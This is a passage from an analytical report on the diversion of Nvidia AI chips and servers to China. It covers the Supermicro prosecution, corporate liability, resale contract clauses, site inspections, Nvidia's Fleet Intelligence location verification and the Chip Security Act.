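Supermicro first responded in July by saying that it was helping the investigation, that it was not a target, and that any misconduct was by individual employees, whom it had suspended (Chen's *Supermicro* (2026)). It also denied that authorities had raided its Taiwan office (Focus Taiwan's *Supermicro says Taiwan office not raided, cooperating with export probe* (2026)). After the charges, it said that its cooperation had led to the arrests of its two former employees. If so, its compliance work worked better here than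 it had with Company-1.

The allegation against the Nvidia manager detained in late July is in one respect more troubling than those against Liaw. Liaw allegedly had to get past the people who approved shipments, whereas prosecutors call the Nvidia manager the "key figure" responsible for authorising the release of the chips. They also say that staff had to check the customer's site in person for any purchase of more than eight high-end servers, but such a rule is of little use if the person applying it is part of the scheme. Prosecutors want the maximum sentence of five years for him and three others. Nvidia said it would work with the authorities to resolve the allegations.

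Jensen Huang had earlier publicly criticised Supermicro's compliance programme and called on the company to improve it. If Taiwanese prosecutors are right, Nvidia had a similar weakness.

### When an employee's crime is also the company's

Liang calls Supermicro a victim, but under US law a company can be guilty of its employees' crime even if they deceived it. The Supreme Court held in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909) that Congress can make a company criminally liable for what its employees do in the course of their work. Federal courts now generally ask whether the employee acted within the scope of the job and meant, at least in part, to benefit the company.

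A company can be convicted even if it had forbidden the conduct. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), an appeals court upheld a hotel company's conviction even though the purchasing agent responsible had acted against instructions. A good compliance programme isn't a complete defence either. In *United States v. Ionia Management* (2009), the appeals court that covers Manhattan refused to require prosecutors to prove that the company lacked an effective programme.

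On the facts alleged, Supermicro would have difficulty with this test. Selling servers was Liaw's and Chang's job, and the company received the revenue. At the 10% gross margin used earlier for a server maker, sales of $2.5 billion would produce about $250 million in gross profit. Courts make a narrow exception for employees who act entirely against their employer's interests, but it fits an employee who steals servers much better than one whose illegal sales bring the company revenue.

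Liaw's seniority would also make it easy to attribute his knowledge to the company. Attribution is harder when no one employee knows the whole story, for example when one knows that a customer has no working data centre and another knows that a Chinese broker is paying the customer's bills. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew. Other courts have been reluctant to allow this where a crime requires intent, and criminal export violations require wilfulness.

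Prosecutors therefore probably could charge Supermicro if they can prove the case against Liaw, but they don't have to. Under Justice Department policy, they should consider how widespread the misconduct was, whether senior managers took part, how good the compliance programme was and whether the company cooperated. Supermicro's cooperation and the deception of its compliance staff count in its favour, while Liaw's rank and the 2006 conviction count against it.

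Prosecutors don't usually charge the executive first. Criminal export cases have traditionally ended in company-wide settlements and outside monitors rather than arrests of executives, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. Cadence's guilty plea followed this pattern. In a very small company, there is little distinction between the company and its owner. Hao Global, a Texas company that smuggled AI chips, pleaded guilty together with its owner in October 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

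BIS could also seek a civil penalty under strict liability if the servers were meant for China from the start. The maximum penalty for the $510 million of servers diverted in spring 2025 would be about $1 billion. A settlement at the same share of sales as Seagate's would be about $140 million, more than twice the gross profit on those servers.

### Dell, HPE and 2CRSi

An outsider could not have told from Supermicro's published policies that it was riskier than its competitors. Dell and HPE also require their resellers to obey export controls.

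HPE and Dell servers have also figured in diversion cases. In the case the Justice Department announced on 20 November 2025, prosecutors alleged that a group based partly in Florida had tried to export ten HPE supercomputers with H100 chips to China, and that law enforcement had stopped the shipments. They did not accuse HPE of wrongdoing. Dell's best-known cases arose outside the United States. Singapore's home affairs minister said in March 2025 that the servers in the country's fraud investigation had come from Dell and Supermicro. In October 2024, Bloomberg had reported that an Indian pharmaceutical company had sent about 1,100 Dell AI servers, worth $300 million, to Russia. A drug company with that many AI servers to sell is a fairly obvious red flag for its supplier, though the supplier may have been a reseller rather than Dell.

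The French server maker 2CRSi, which says it reported a client to the authorities, contrasts more sharply with Supermicro. If its account is right, its managers acted on a warning about a paying customer, while Supermicro's compliance staff allegedly could not get the same result with Company-1.

These cases do not show that Dell, HPE or 2CRSi has a better compliance programme than Supermicro. Smugglers take whichever servers they can get, so how often a brand appears in court cases depends partly on how many servers it sells. The Supermicro case differs in who allegedly took part, since the suspects in the HPE and Dell cases were customers or resellers. No published policy shows whether a company's compliance staff could stop a founder.

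### What makes a compliance programme independent

Under the US Sentencing Guidelines, whose rules on corporate fines mainly concern other kinds of crime, a large company normally loses credit for its compliance programme if a senior executive took part in the offence. It can keep the credit if the people running the programme report directly to the board or a board committee, the programme found the offence before outsiders did, the company promptly reported it, and nobody running the programme was involved. On the public evidence, Supermicro would fail at least the second condition for Company-1, because its audits did not uncover the scheme.

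A compliance department's independence is usually said to depend on its chief's reporting line, the power to stop shipments, and pay that does not rise with sales. The Supermicro case mostly concerns the power to stop shipments. The compliance team did stop a shipment, but it seems to have lacked control over when the shipment resumed. A hold is much weaker if sales executives can press for its release, supply the evidence used to justify it or influence who carries out the audit, as prosecutors allege happened here. A stronger rule would let only the compliance chief lift a hold, in writing, on evidence that compliance staff had obtained themselves.

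The reporting line matters too, but reporting to the board would not have been enough, because Liaw was on it. A compliance chief needs access to a committee with no executives on it. The findings of Supermicro's trade compliance review now go directly to its independent directors. Nvidia's new compliance chief, who will report to Huang as well as the board, also needs access to a committee without executives.

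The case offers little evidence about compliance officers' pay, and nothing made public suggests that Supermicro tied it to sales. Pay may matter more for sales staff. A company could hold back their commission on large orders until it has confirmed that the customer is using the servers, but this would do little to prevent bribery. Buyers in China have paid a premium of roughly $500,000 for a B300 server. At that premium, 74 servers would bring in an extra $37 million, leaving smugglers plenty of money to bribe sales or compliance staff.

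A company can guard against a corrupt insider by requiring approval from two people who report to different managers. If the Nvidia manager in Taiwan could release the chips alone, a second person checking the data centre separately would have made the alleged scheme harder to carry out. The rule would delay honest orders, but a company could apply it only to large ones.

*Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, argues more generally that leaving checks to companies has limits. The Supermicro case partly supports this. The compliance team had doubts by late 2024, yet Company-1 was still placing orders after the August 2025 audit, and the government exposed the scheme. But a government inspector who relied on the same customer's documents could have made the same mistake. The team's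 holds and audits may still have been useful, because each one allegedly forced the defendants to produce more false records, which are now part of the case against them.

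## Can contracts stop resale?

A server maker's compliance staff can question the distributor that places an order, but they may never deal with the company that buys from the distributor. Sellers try to bind that company through contracts. The distributor promises to obey US export law and to obtain the same promise from its customer, who is supposed to obtain it from the next buyer. How well these promises prevent diversion depends on whether anyone can detect a breach and act on it.

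### What the buyer promises

The most basic clause is an export compliance warranty, a promise to obey export law. Supermicro's standard customer terms, on its web page *Use of This Site*, allow buyers to transfer products only "in compliance with export Laws" and require them to sign export papers on request. The same wording appears in Supermicro's *Standard Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020), which predates the AI chip controls by almost two years. Supermicro may have added stricter terms to its contracts with particular customers.

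Buyers already have to obey US export law, but the warranty gives the seller its own right to cancel a contract without waiting for BIS to act.

A resale ban goes further, because even a lawful resale can break it. Nvidia's *Terms of Sale* (2025), which cover its web shop, require customers to buy "for your own personal or business use, but not for resale". Server makers could not operate under that rule. Nvidia allows individual sales agreements to replace its standard terms, and its larger customers may have them. These agreements are usually confidential, so outsiders can't tell what Nvidia requires of Supermicro or Dell.

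Dell's *Reseller Terms of Sale (India)* (2024) bar resellers from selling outside India, to other resellers or through auction sites without Dell's written approval. Resellers also may not hold stock for future sales unless Dell agrees. This rule should help prevent diversion, because it means a reseller needs a customer before it orders. However, the sales ban covers indirect sales only if the reseller makes them "knowingly".

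Dell publishes similar terms for resellers in many countries, including Singapore and Malaysia. Dell's *Online Terms Table* (2026) refers distributors only to their signed agreements. Competition law can limit a territorial ban. Dell's *UK Reseller Terms of Sale* let partners based in the European Union or the wider European Economic Area resell to end users in other member countries.

An end-use certificate combines a statement of fact with a promise about the future. If a buyer lies about its plans when it signs, the seller may have a claim for fraud or misrepresentation. The buyer may also violate the EAR if the seller repeats the lie to the US government, because the ban on false statements covers those made through another person. If the buyer signs honestly and later changes its mind, the seller has only a claim for breach of contract.

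The Florida reseller xByte Technologies publishes the certificate it uses for Nvidia hardware, the *Export Compliance Certification & End-Use Statement* (2026). The customer promises not to send the products to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, or use them for military purposes. BIS recommends a certificate that names all the parties, but this form has spaces for the customer's name and address and none for the end user, the data centre or the serial numbers. A company that intends to resell the chips could therefore sign it truthfully before finding a buyer. The form also does not mention renting out computing power.

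The last promise is to pass the same terms down the chain, which lawyers call a flow-down clause. Dell requires its Indian resellers to bind end users to "terms no less restrictive" than its own trade rules. The reseller boxxe has its own version, the *Dell Trade Compliance Terms*, which requires customers to check the end users of Dell products against US lists of restricted parties.

Ingram Micro, one of the world's largest technology distributors, asks for less on this point. Its customers give warranties about their own resales and exports, but its *Trade Compliance and Export Requirements* say only that a customer "shall inform its customers" that the products may be controlled, which does not commit those buyers to anything. The *Statement of Assurance* from Tech Data, another large distributor, has buyers accept responsibility for obtaining any export licence.

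### What the seller can check or withhold

Audit rights let a seller check whether buyers keep these promises. Dell requires Indian resellers to keep records of sales and end use for ten years. It can inspect their premises and ask for access to their staff, customers and end-user contracts. A reseller that refuses commits a material breach. Dell pays for the audit unless it finds a discrepancy of at least 5% in what the reseller disclosed.

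xByte Technologies can ask to see invoices, shipping documents and end-use statements, but its form gives it no right to enter a customer's building. Supermicro reserves the right to audit its suppliers' facilities and records, but has no equivalent right over customers in its standard terms. It audited Company-1 anyway, perhaps under a separate agreement or because a customer that wants more servers has reason to cooperate.

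Suppliers can use sales reports to identify customers they have never dealt with. Members of Nvidia's partner programme agree to let Nvidia obtain their "monthly sales data and metrics" from their distributors. The terms do not require the data to name the final customer, but by combining reports from several distributors, Nvidia could see that one partner is buying far more than any single distributor realises. Dell's Indian terms do not require regular reports, so Dell would have to ask for the records.

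The seller's quickest response is to end the relationship. Dell can terminate an Indian reseller's contract immediately if, "in its sole judgment", it believes the reseller is involved in illegal activity. NVIDIA can remove a partner from its programme for any reason, and neither company has to prove diversion in court first.

Sellers can also withhold warranty service and support. Dell has no warranty obligation for equipment "moved from the Installation Site without Dell's consent" or for machines with altered or removed identification marks. NVIDIA limits the warranty on its small DGX Spark computer to the original owner. Customers with NVIDIA enterprise support must report when they move equipment. One stated purpose is to get replacement parts to the right address, but a customer who reports honestly would also reveal a sale to another site.

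Nvidia keeps more control over its software because it licenses the software instead of selling it. Under the general software licence from NVIDIA (2026), the customer may not transfer its rights, and Nvidia can terminate the agreement if the customer's use breaks the law. The software may also collect data to check compliance with the licence. But terminating the agreement does not necessarily stop an installed copy from working.

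The table compares four sets of published terms. Individual contracts may be stricter.

| Clause | Dell, Indian resellers | Supermicro, customers | xByte, customers | Nvidia, partner programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export compliance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only a general promise to obey the law |
| Resale needs consent | Outside India or to another reseller | No | No, but resale must be lawful | No |
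| End-use certificate | Not in these terms | Export papers on request | Yes, without naming the end user | No |
| Same terms for the next buyer | Yes | No | No | No |
| Audit of the buyer | Records and premises | No | Records only | No |
| Regular sales reports | No | No | No | Monthly data on request |
| Ending supply or membership | Immediately for export breaches | No specific export clause | Can stop shipments | At any time |
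| Loss of warranty or support after a move | Yes | Not in these terms | No | No |

Dell's terms are the strictest of the four, partly because Dell wrote them for companies whose business is resale, while Supermicro's standard terms also cover customers who will use the machines themselves.

### Why suing may achieve little

A contract normally binds only the companies that agree to it. Dell tries to get round this by requiring resellers to name it as a beneficiary of their contracts with end users, so that it can enforce those contracts itself. Whether a supplier can sue an end user, such as a neocloud, in this way depends on which country's law governs the contract. Singapore passed a law in 2001 that generally lets an outsider enforce a contract if the contract says so. Malaysian courts have kept the older rule that outsiders generally cannot, following a 1968 decision, *Kepong Prospecting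 v. Schmidt*.

The supplier usually no longer owns the goods by the time they are resold. Supermicro transfers title when it makes the products available to the carrier at its own facility, unless the parties agree otherwise. It keeps a claim on the goods as security for payment, and Dell's Indian terms also protect Dell's interest in unpaid equipment. But these terms don't let a supplier repossess goods from a smuggler who has paid in full.

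Nvidia cannot rely on its US patents to control a resale either. The printer maker Lexmark sold toner cartridges on condition that buyers use them only once, but another company refilled used cartridges and sold them. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the Supreme Court held that Lexmark's patent rights in a cartridge ended when Lexmark sold it, whether in the United States or abroad. Lexmark could still enforce the condition against its own customers under contract law, but it could not use its patents against the refiller.

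A seller with a claim must still prove what happened. The invoices may be in Malaysia, the freight records in Hong Kong and the servers in Shanghai. Choosing a home court does not solve this, and the seller must still enforce any judgment. Supermicro's standard terms send disputes to the courts of Santa Clara County, California, but a Malaysian buyer with no American assets could ignore a judgment until Supermicro found a way to enforce it abroad. Suing in China would be riskier, because a 2021 law lets Chinese companies sue those who carry out foreign measures that China considers discriminatory.

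The seller must also show a loss, which is hard if the buyer has paid in full. A fine from BIS would be a clearer loss, but some courts are reluctant to let a company pass on a penalty for its own violation. Supermicro limits each side's liability to the price of the goods and services. On a $30 million sale, it could recover at most $30 million from the buyer, while BIS could fine it up to $60 million. Dell's Indian resellers, by contrast, agree to cover third-party claims against Dell that arise from their export violations.

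A contract can set a penalty in advance, but the penalty may have to be very large. Suppose a buyer expects to make $15 million by reselling those $30 million of servers in China, and the seller has a one-in-five chance of proving the breach and collecting. The penalty would have to exceed $75 million, or two and a half times the price, to make the resale unprofitable on average. Courts in many countries would refuse to enforce a sum so far above the seller's loss. The threat of losing future supplies could make a smaller penalty enough, but only for buyers that want to stay in business.

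Contracts work better when the parties have a continuing relationship. Greenberg Traurig advises data centre landlords to require tenants to obey US law and to reserve the right to end the lease if they do not, preferably with the remaining rent due immediately. It also recommends that customers recertify regularly. A landlord can see whether the tenant's machines are still in the building, and the tenant has to keep paying. A seller that leased out its servers would have similar advantages and would still own the machines.

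### When an audit right creates knowledge

Using an audit right can increase the seller's legal exposure. If Dell inspects a reseller and finds that 50 servers are missing, it has a red flag to resolve before supplying that reseller again. BIS could also use the audit's findings to show that Dell had knowledge.

Not using a contractual right to inspect a customer's records can also be dangerous for the seller. If a freight company warns the seller that the customer's servers are going to Hong Kong and the seller decides not to inspect, BIS could treat that decision as evidence of self-blinding, meaning that the seller was avoiding the truth. Choosing not to audit a customer that looks honest is not necessarily self-blinding.

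A lawyer concerned only with liability might therefore prefer a contract without an audit clause. Morrison Foerster, however, advises infrastructure suppliers and data centre operators to seek audit rights where feasible and to require customers to cooperate with end-use checks. This is probably the better advice for chip sellers too, because a seller without an audit clause would still have to resolve the warning from the freight company but would have fewer ways to do it.

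### The European Union's compulsory clause

Article 12g of Regulation 833/2014, which the EU added in December 2023, requires European exporters of certain goods to contractually prohibit buyers outside the EU from re-exporting them to Russia or for use there. Sales to listed partner countries, such as the United States and Japan, are exempt. The rule has applied since 20 March 2024, with a transition period for older contracts. The goods include firearms, aviation products and a list of "common high priority items" that Russia wants for its weapons, including processors and other computer hardware.

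The contract must include "adequate remedies" for a breach, and an exporter that learns of a breach must tell its national authority. US law imposes no general duty to report a diversion. The European Commission's model clause also has the buyer monitor resellers further down the chain. Its suggested remedies are termination and a financial penalty, with the amount left blank.

Since 26 December 2024, a related provision, Article 12gb, has required sellers of the high priority items to assess the risk that their goods will reach Russia, document the assessment and adopt procedures to reduce the risk. Companies that sell these items only within the EU or to the partner countries are exempt. Other sellers must also ensure that foreign subsidiaries they control do the same. The EU requires some due diligence even without a red flag, whereas BIS's standing guidance does not.

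The rules have affected what companies write in their contracts. The Taiwanese computer maker ASUS has a separate "EU Sanctions Compliance Clause" in its *Export Control and Sanctions Compliance Appendix*. The clause might be difficult to enforce, because ASUS says the laws of the EU and its member states govern it. The EU has no general contract law, and contract law differs among its 27 members, so a court might first have to decide which country's law applied.

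It is much harder to tell whether the clause has reduced diversion. Four days after the EU adopted it, the United States threatened foreign banks with sanctions for handling payments connected with Russia's military industry. A later fall in shipments could be due to banks' caution, the EU clause or other controls. The clause also applies only to Russia, so a European server maker does not prohibit resale to China by including it in a contract.

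### A false signature in the chain

Suppose Nvidia sells processors to a Californian server maker, which builds 100 servers and sells them to a Singapore distributor for $30 million. The distributor resells them to a Malaysian cloud company. Each buyer promises to follow US export law and to get the same promise from the next buyer. The cloud company signs an end-use certificate naming a data centre in Johor, but it has already agreed to sell the servers to a buyer in Shanghai.

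The distributor can sue the cloud company for breach of contract or for lying, and can cancel any remaining orders. But if the cloud company is a shell, it may have no money left by the time the distributor wins. The distributor, which may not have known about the plan, also has to explain the missing servers to its own supplier.

The server maker has a contract only with the distributor. If the distributor promised to include certain terms and screen its customer, it may have kept both promises, leaving the server maker with no claim against it. A promise to prevent diversion, whoever causes it, would be stronger. Dell's Indian terms come close to this for military uses, because the reseller must "ensure" that the products do not go to military users. For other diversions, the server maker could stop supplying the distributor, refuse to service the missing machines and use any audit rights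 it has.

Nvidia is one step further from the diversion, and its own customer, the server maker, may have done nothing wrong. Nvidia could refuse support, end any software licences it can connect to the servers and ask server makers to stop supplying the cloud company. These steps may prevent the next diversion, but neither Nvidia nor the server maker can use its contract with its own customer to recover the 100 servers from Shanghai.

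If the distributor is lying, the Malaysian company may not exist, and the distributor may have written the company's certificate itself. The server maker would then have a direct claim against the distributor, but an audit would begin with the distributor's own records. According to Morrison Foerster, prosecutors in the Florida case involving HPE supercomputers say the group created fake contracts with supposed end users in Malaysia and Thailand. In another case, smugglers allegedly used American front buyers and relabelled the hardware with a fictitious brand. The first seller's records would have shown a domestic customer, and the new labels would have made the machines harder to trace.

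Sellers have mostly responded to suspected diversion without suing the buyer. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, Supermicro held up Company-1's shipments, and 2CRSi says it reported its client to the authorities. A supplier has little reason to spend years proving that a buyer breached a resale clause when it can refuse the next order immediately. Sellers may also have settled other disputes privately.

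## Can sellers verify where chips are after delivery?

Refusing a customer's next order does little good unless the supplier knows what happened to the last one. Chip sellers used to stress that they no longer owned the goods after a sale. According to McGuire's *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), Huang kept to part of this position at the Senate hearing in December 2026, when he said that nobody could hold him accountable for which companies his customers sold chips to. Yet three days earlier, NVIDIA had promised to "continue conducting post-shipment verifications at customer sites" and to require many foreign cloud companies to run software that can estimate a chip's location.

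### Visits to customers

In late 2024 the US Commerce Department asked Nvidia how its chips had been reaching China. Nvidia then asked Dell and Supermicro to spot-check customers in South-East Asia, according to TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up*, which summarises reports by The Information and Reuters. Five people involved in smuggling told The Information that Supermicro's recent inspections had not caught them.

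These people were anonymous and may have been boasting. But there is little other evidence of how well the spot checks work, because the companies do not appear to have published how many customers they visited or how many servers they failed to find. Supermicro replied that it followed all US export control requirements, which does not show whether its inspections worked.

Nvidia gives no totals for its own visits either. Its visits to Megaspeed raised the concerns that made Nvidia stop selling to the company, even without a full count of the chips there. A visitor can notice reluctance, idle equipment or a half-built hall without a complete list of what should be there.

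The US government makes its own checks through export control officers, whom BIS stations at embassies and consulates. In the early 2020s BIS had about a dozen of these officers worldwide and made somewhat more than a thousand end-use checks a year on goods of every kind. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, but in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) expect the agency to remain short of resources even if it gets the money. They rate on-site inspections as highly effective but so expensive that BIS should save them for high-risk exports.

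An inspector also has to know which machines should be at the site. BIS has records of what companies have shipped to a customer, but not of what the customer has now, and its general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could accredit private auditors to do some of this work, though no such accreditation exists yet.

### The 2,107 servers

One of the few checks with a published figure is the audit of Company-1, the South-East Asian buyer in the Supermicro case. Supermicro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the real equipment had already gone to China and that the machines on display were stand-ins. They also say that one auditor was away, staying with a buyer in the region.

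Even a genuine count of 2,107 servers would have left the auditors with about three-quarters of the hardware, by value, still to find. At $300,000 each, those servers would have cost about $630 million, roughly a quarter of the $2.5 billion that Company-1 spent in 2024 and 2025.

Commerce Department officials made their own inspection in December 2025. Prosecutors allege that the broker Willy Sun helped to deceive them as well as the company's auditors.

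Avellar and Grunewald conclude from the case that inspectors should get the names of the customer's representatives in advance, verify their identity on arrival, and check that the machines actually run. In their view, serial numbers on labels are useful for a first screening, but having a switched-on chip prove its identity cryptographically is a stronger check.

### How much a sample can reveal

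Inspectors do not need to examine every server if they can choose which ones to see. Suppose a seller's records list N servers at a site, and M of them are missing. An inspector picks n serial numbers at random from the list and asks to see those machines. The chance that at least one of them is missing is

1 − C(N − M, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. When n is small compared with N, this is close to 1 − (1 − M/N)ⁿ. The table uses N = 2,107 and assumes that the inspector can reliably identify each machine.

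| Share missing | 10 servers checked | 30 checked | 100 checked | 300 checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (21 servers) | 10% | 26% | 64% | 96% |
| 5% (105) | 40% | 79% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% (211) | 65% | 96% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% (1,054) | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If 10% of a site's servers are missing, checking 30 at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. The size of the site makes little difference, so checking 30 random serial numbers from Megaspeed's 136,000 GPUs would reveal a 10% loss about as often. Small losses are much harder to detect, and some have innocent explanations. A study that Avellar and Grunewald cite found that a US supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 GPUs a year. At that rate, a site with 2,107 eight-chip servers would replace about 76 chips a year, so an inspector who finds one missing should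 ask for the repair records before suspecting diversion.

The calculation fails if the site chooses which servers the inspector sees. A site that has lost 1,054 of its 2,107 servers still has 1,053, so it can pass any inspection of up to that many. The chance of detecting the loss then falls from nearly 100% to zero. The list of serial numbers must also come from the seller or the government, because a customer could leave missing servers off its own list.

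Even a complete and honest count shows only what was there on the day. If inspectors come every twelve months, a server that disappears at a random time goes unnoticed for six months on average. More frequent visits shorten the delay but cost more. Visits at short notice give a dishonest customer less time to prepare. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a blog post by a non-lawyer, criticises a bill in Congress for requiring "periodic" audits without saying that they must be random or at short notice. The criticism is fair, though the Commerce Department could presumably add the requirement when it writes the detailed rules.

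Avellar and Grunewald also propose asking owners to bring chips to the inspector. BIS would pick serial numbers at random from a central registry, and each owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby US embassy or similar office. The same probabilities apply, because BIS chooses the chips. Thirty requests would be a small burden for Megaspeed, since a fleet of 136,000 chips would replace about 600 a year at the supercomputing centre's rate. But the registry does not exist, embassies would need trained staff and secure storage, and the idea is untested in export control.

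### How Fleet Intelligence works

Nvidia tries to learn about its chips between visits through Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in 2025 as an optional tool for managing data centres. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each machine and enrols the machine with a code from Nvidia's website. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, the machine appears on the customer's dashboard within about five minutes.

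The agent then sends Nvidia's service a stream of readings, including how busy each processor is, its temperature and power use, and any faults. It also records the machine's hardware and software versions. It cannot change the machine's settings. Customers can read the agent's source code and inspect a sample of the data it collects.

A separate procedure, called attestation, establishes that a chip is genuine. The chip measures its own firmware and signs the measurements with a certificate that Nvidia can trace to its master key. A remote service compares the measurements with the expected values, daily or on request, and returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia supports attestation in Fleet Intelligence only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so the tool can monitor an H100 or H200 but cannot confirm its identity this way. Many of the servers that Company-1 bought contained those older chips.

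Attestation identifies the chip but not its location. Fleet Intelligence estimates location by combining its readings with message travel times, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Neither Nvidia's introduction to the service nor its user guide explains how this works, but the general method is well known. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a new request and times the signed reply. The signature shows which chip replied, and the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the landmark.

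Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The message has to go both ways, so a chip that replies in t milliseconds can be at most 100 × t kilometres from the landmark. If a landmark in Singapore receives a reply in 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 kilometres. It could be in Johor but not in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds.

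A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location. If a chip takes 40 milliseconds to reply, it could be in Shanghai or on a congested network in Johor. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls such evidence "one-sided" because a short delay places a chip near a landmark, but a long one does not show that it is far away. The remedy is to place trusted landmarks close to where the chips are supposed to be. Using several landmarks narrows the possible location to the area where the circles around them overlap.

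In that paper's tests, the method located one chip to within 79 kilometres where landmarks were dense and another to within 298 kilometres where the nearest landmark was farther away. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the best accuracy at about 20 miles, or 32 kilometres, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two data centres in Johor, or even Johor from Singapore across the strait. A sale to a neighbouring Chinese-owned company would need a licence, but the timing measurements might not reveal it.

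The dashboard also groups machines into "compute zones", such as a data centre or a country, but the customer chooses the zone for each machine. An auditor should therefore treat a zone as the customer's statement about where a machine is, not as a measurement.

### What the tool leaves out

Fleet Intelligence cannot show who is using a chip. Its readings may show that a server is running at full load, but not whether the customer is a Malaysian bank or Alibaba. To enforce the November 2026 controls on remote access, BIS would still need the cloud company's customer records, and someone would have to check that they were accurate.

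The tool also cannot locate a chip until someone has installed the hardware and connected it to a network, so it would not have shown what was in Megaspeed's warehouses. A seller could partly address this by requiring customers to enrol each machine by a fixed date after delivery and visiting those who miss the deadline.

If an enrolled customer stops reporting, Nvidia cannot tell why from the silence alone. The machines may be in China, but they may also be under repair, switched off for lack of tenants or cut off by a network fault. Nvidia cannot shut them down remotely, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. Nvidia did not announce a penalty for customers who stop reporting, but it could ask for an explanation, send an inspector and hold back further supplies. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a similar sequence, in which delay-based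 checks run continuously and an anomaly leads to a video or on-site inspection. Unexplained silence from a large site would also be a red flag.

Old records may be gone by the time investigators want them. Fleet Intelligence keeps data for 365 days by default, and customers can change the period. The government took more than 365 days to investigate Megaspeed.

Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs, but gives no total for comparison. Megaspeed alone imported more than that, and Nvidia's own cloud service runs hundreds of thousands. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs in about a year. Each Blackwell chip has two processor dies, so if he was counting dies, Nvidia had shipped three million chips. In that case, 100,000 would be about 3% of one year's Blackwell shipments, and a smaller share of all the Nvidia chips in use. Nvidia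 has not said how many of the covered GPUs are in the countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion.

Fleet Intelligence's coverage should grow as Nvidia requires more cloud companies to use it. In early November 2026 Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in South-East Asia had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November Nvidia announced that all neoclouds from outside the United States would have to use the service, but it gave no start date, as Voltgrid News notes. The announcement did not extend the requirement to American cloud companies, ordinary businesses or distributors holding stock. It also did not make clear whether neoclouds must enrol the chips they already own, which matters a great deal for finding hardware that may have been diverted before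 2026.

### The fight over compulsory tracking

Nvidia's requirement is a change of direction. The Chip Security Act, a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism on exported AI chips so that officials could check whether someone had diverted them. Nvidia answered such proposals with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

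Nvidia was apparently more positive in private. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says its representatives responded to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this. By then, the company had already built much of the technology. In December 2025, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that Nvidia had been privately demonstrating a location feature.

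Tracking now looks feasible, at least for country-level checks on recent chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. Even the highest figure is less than 0.01% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide.

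The security objection is more serious, because any program that communicates with the outside gives attackers another target, and a remote off switch in the wrong hands could disable a hospital's or a bank's computers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill's text cannot be read as requiring kill switches or geofencing (limits on where a chip will work). Fleet Intelligence has neither. This answers the fear of a remote shutdown, but customers still have to trust Nvidia to protect the data it receives, even though they can inspect the agent's code.

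Those data are commercially sensitive. They could reveal how many chips a cloud company has and how much of its capacity is idle, and Nvidia, which runs its own cloud service, would hold them. A tool designed only for export control would not need most of this information, such as temperature and workload. It could collect only the chip's identity, the attestation result and the message delay. Nvidia could reassure foreign customers by offering this narrower version to those who only want to comply with export controls.

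Customers may also distrust a product that sends information to an American company for American officials to use. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chips, which Nvidia denied. Buyers elsewhere might start to prefer chips without tracking, but for now many seem to want Nvidia's hardware enough to accept tracking. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, worries that the November licence rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". He is still willing to adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helps his customers get approval (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

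Congress may soon require some form of verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act unanimously in March 2026, and by November lawmakers were considering it and two other chip bills for the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for adding chip measures to that bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

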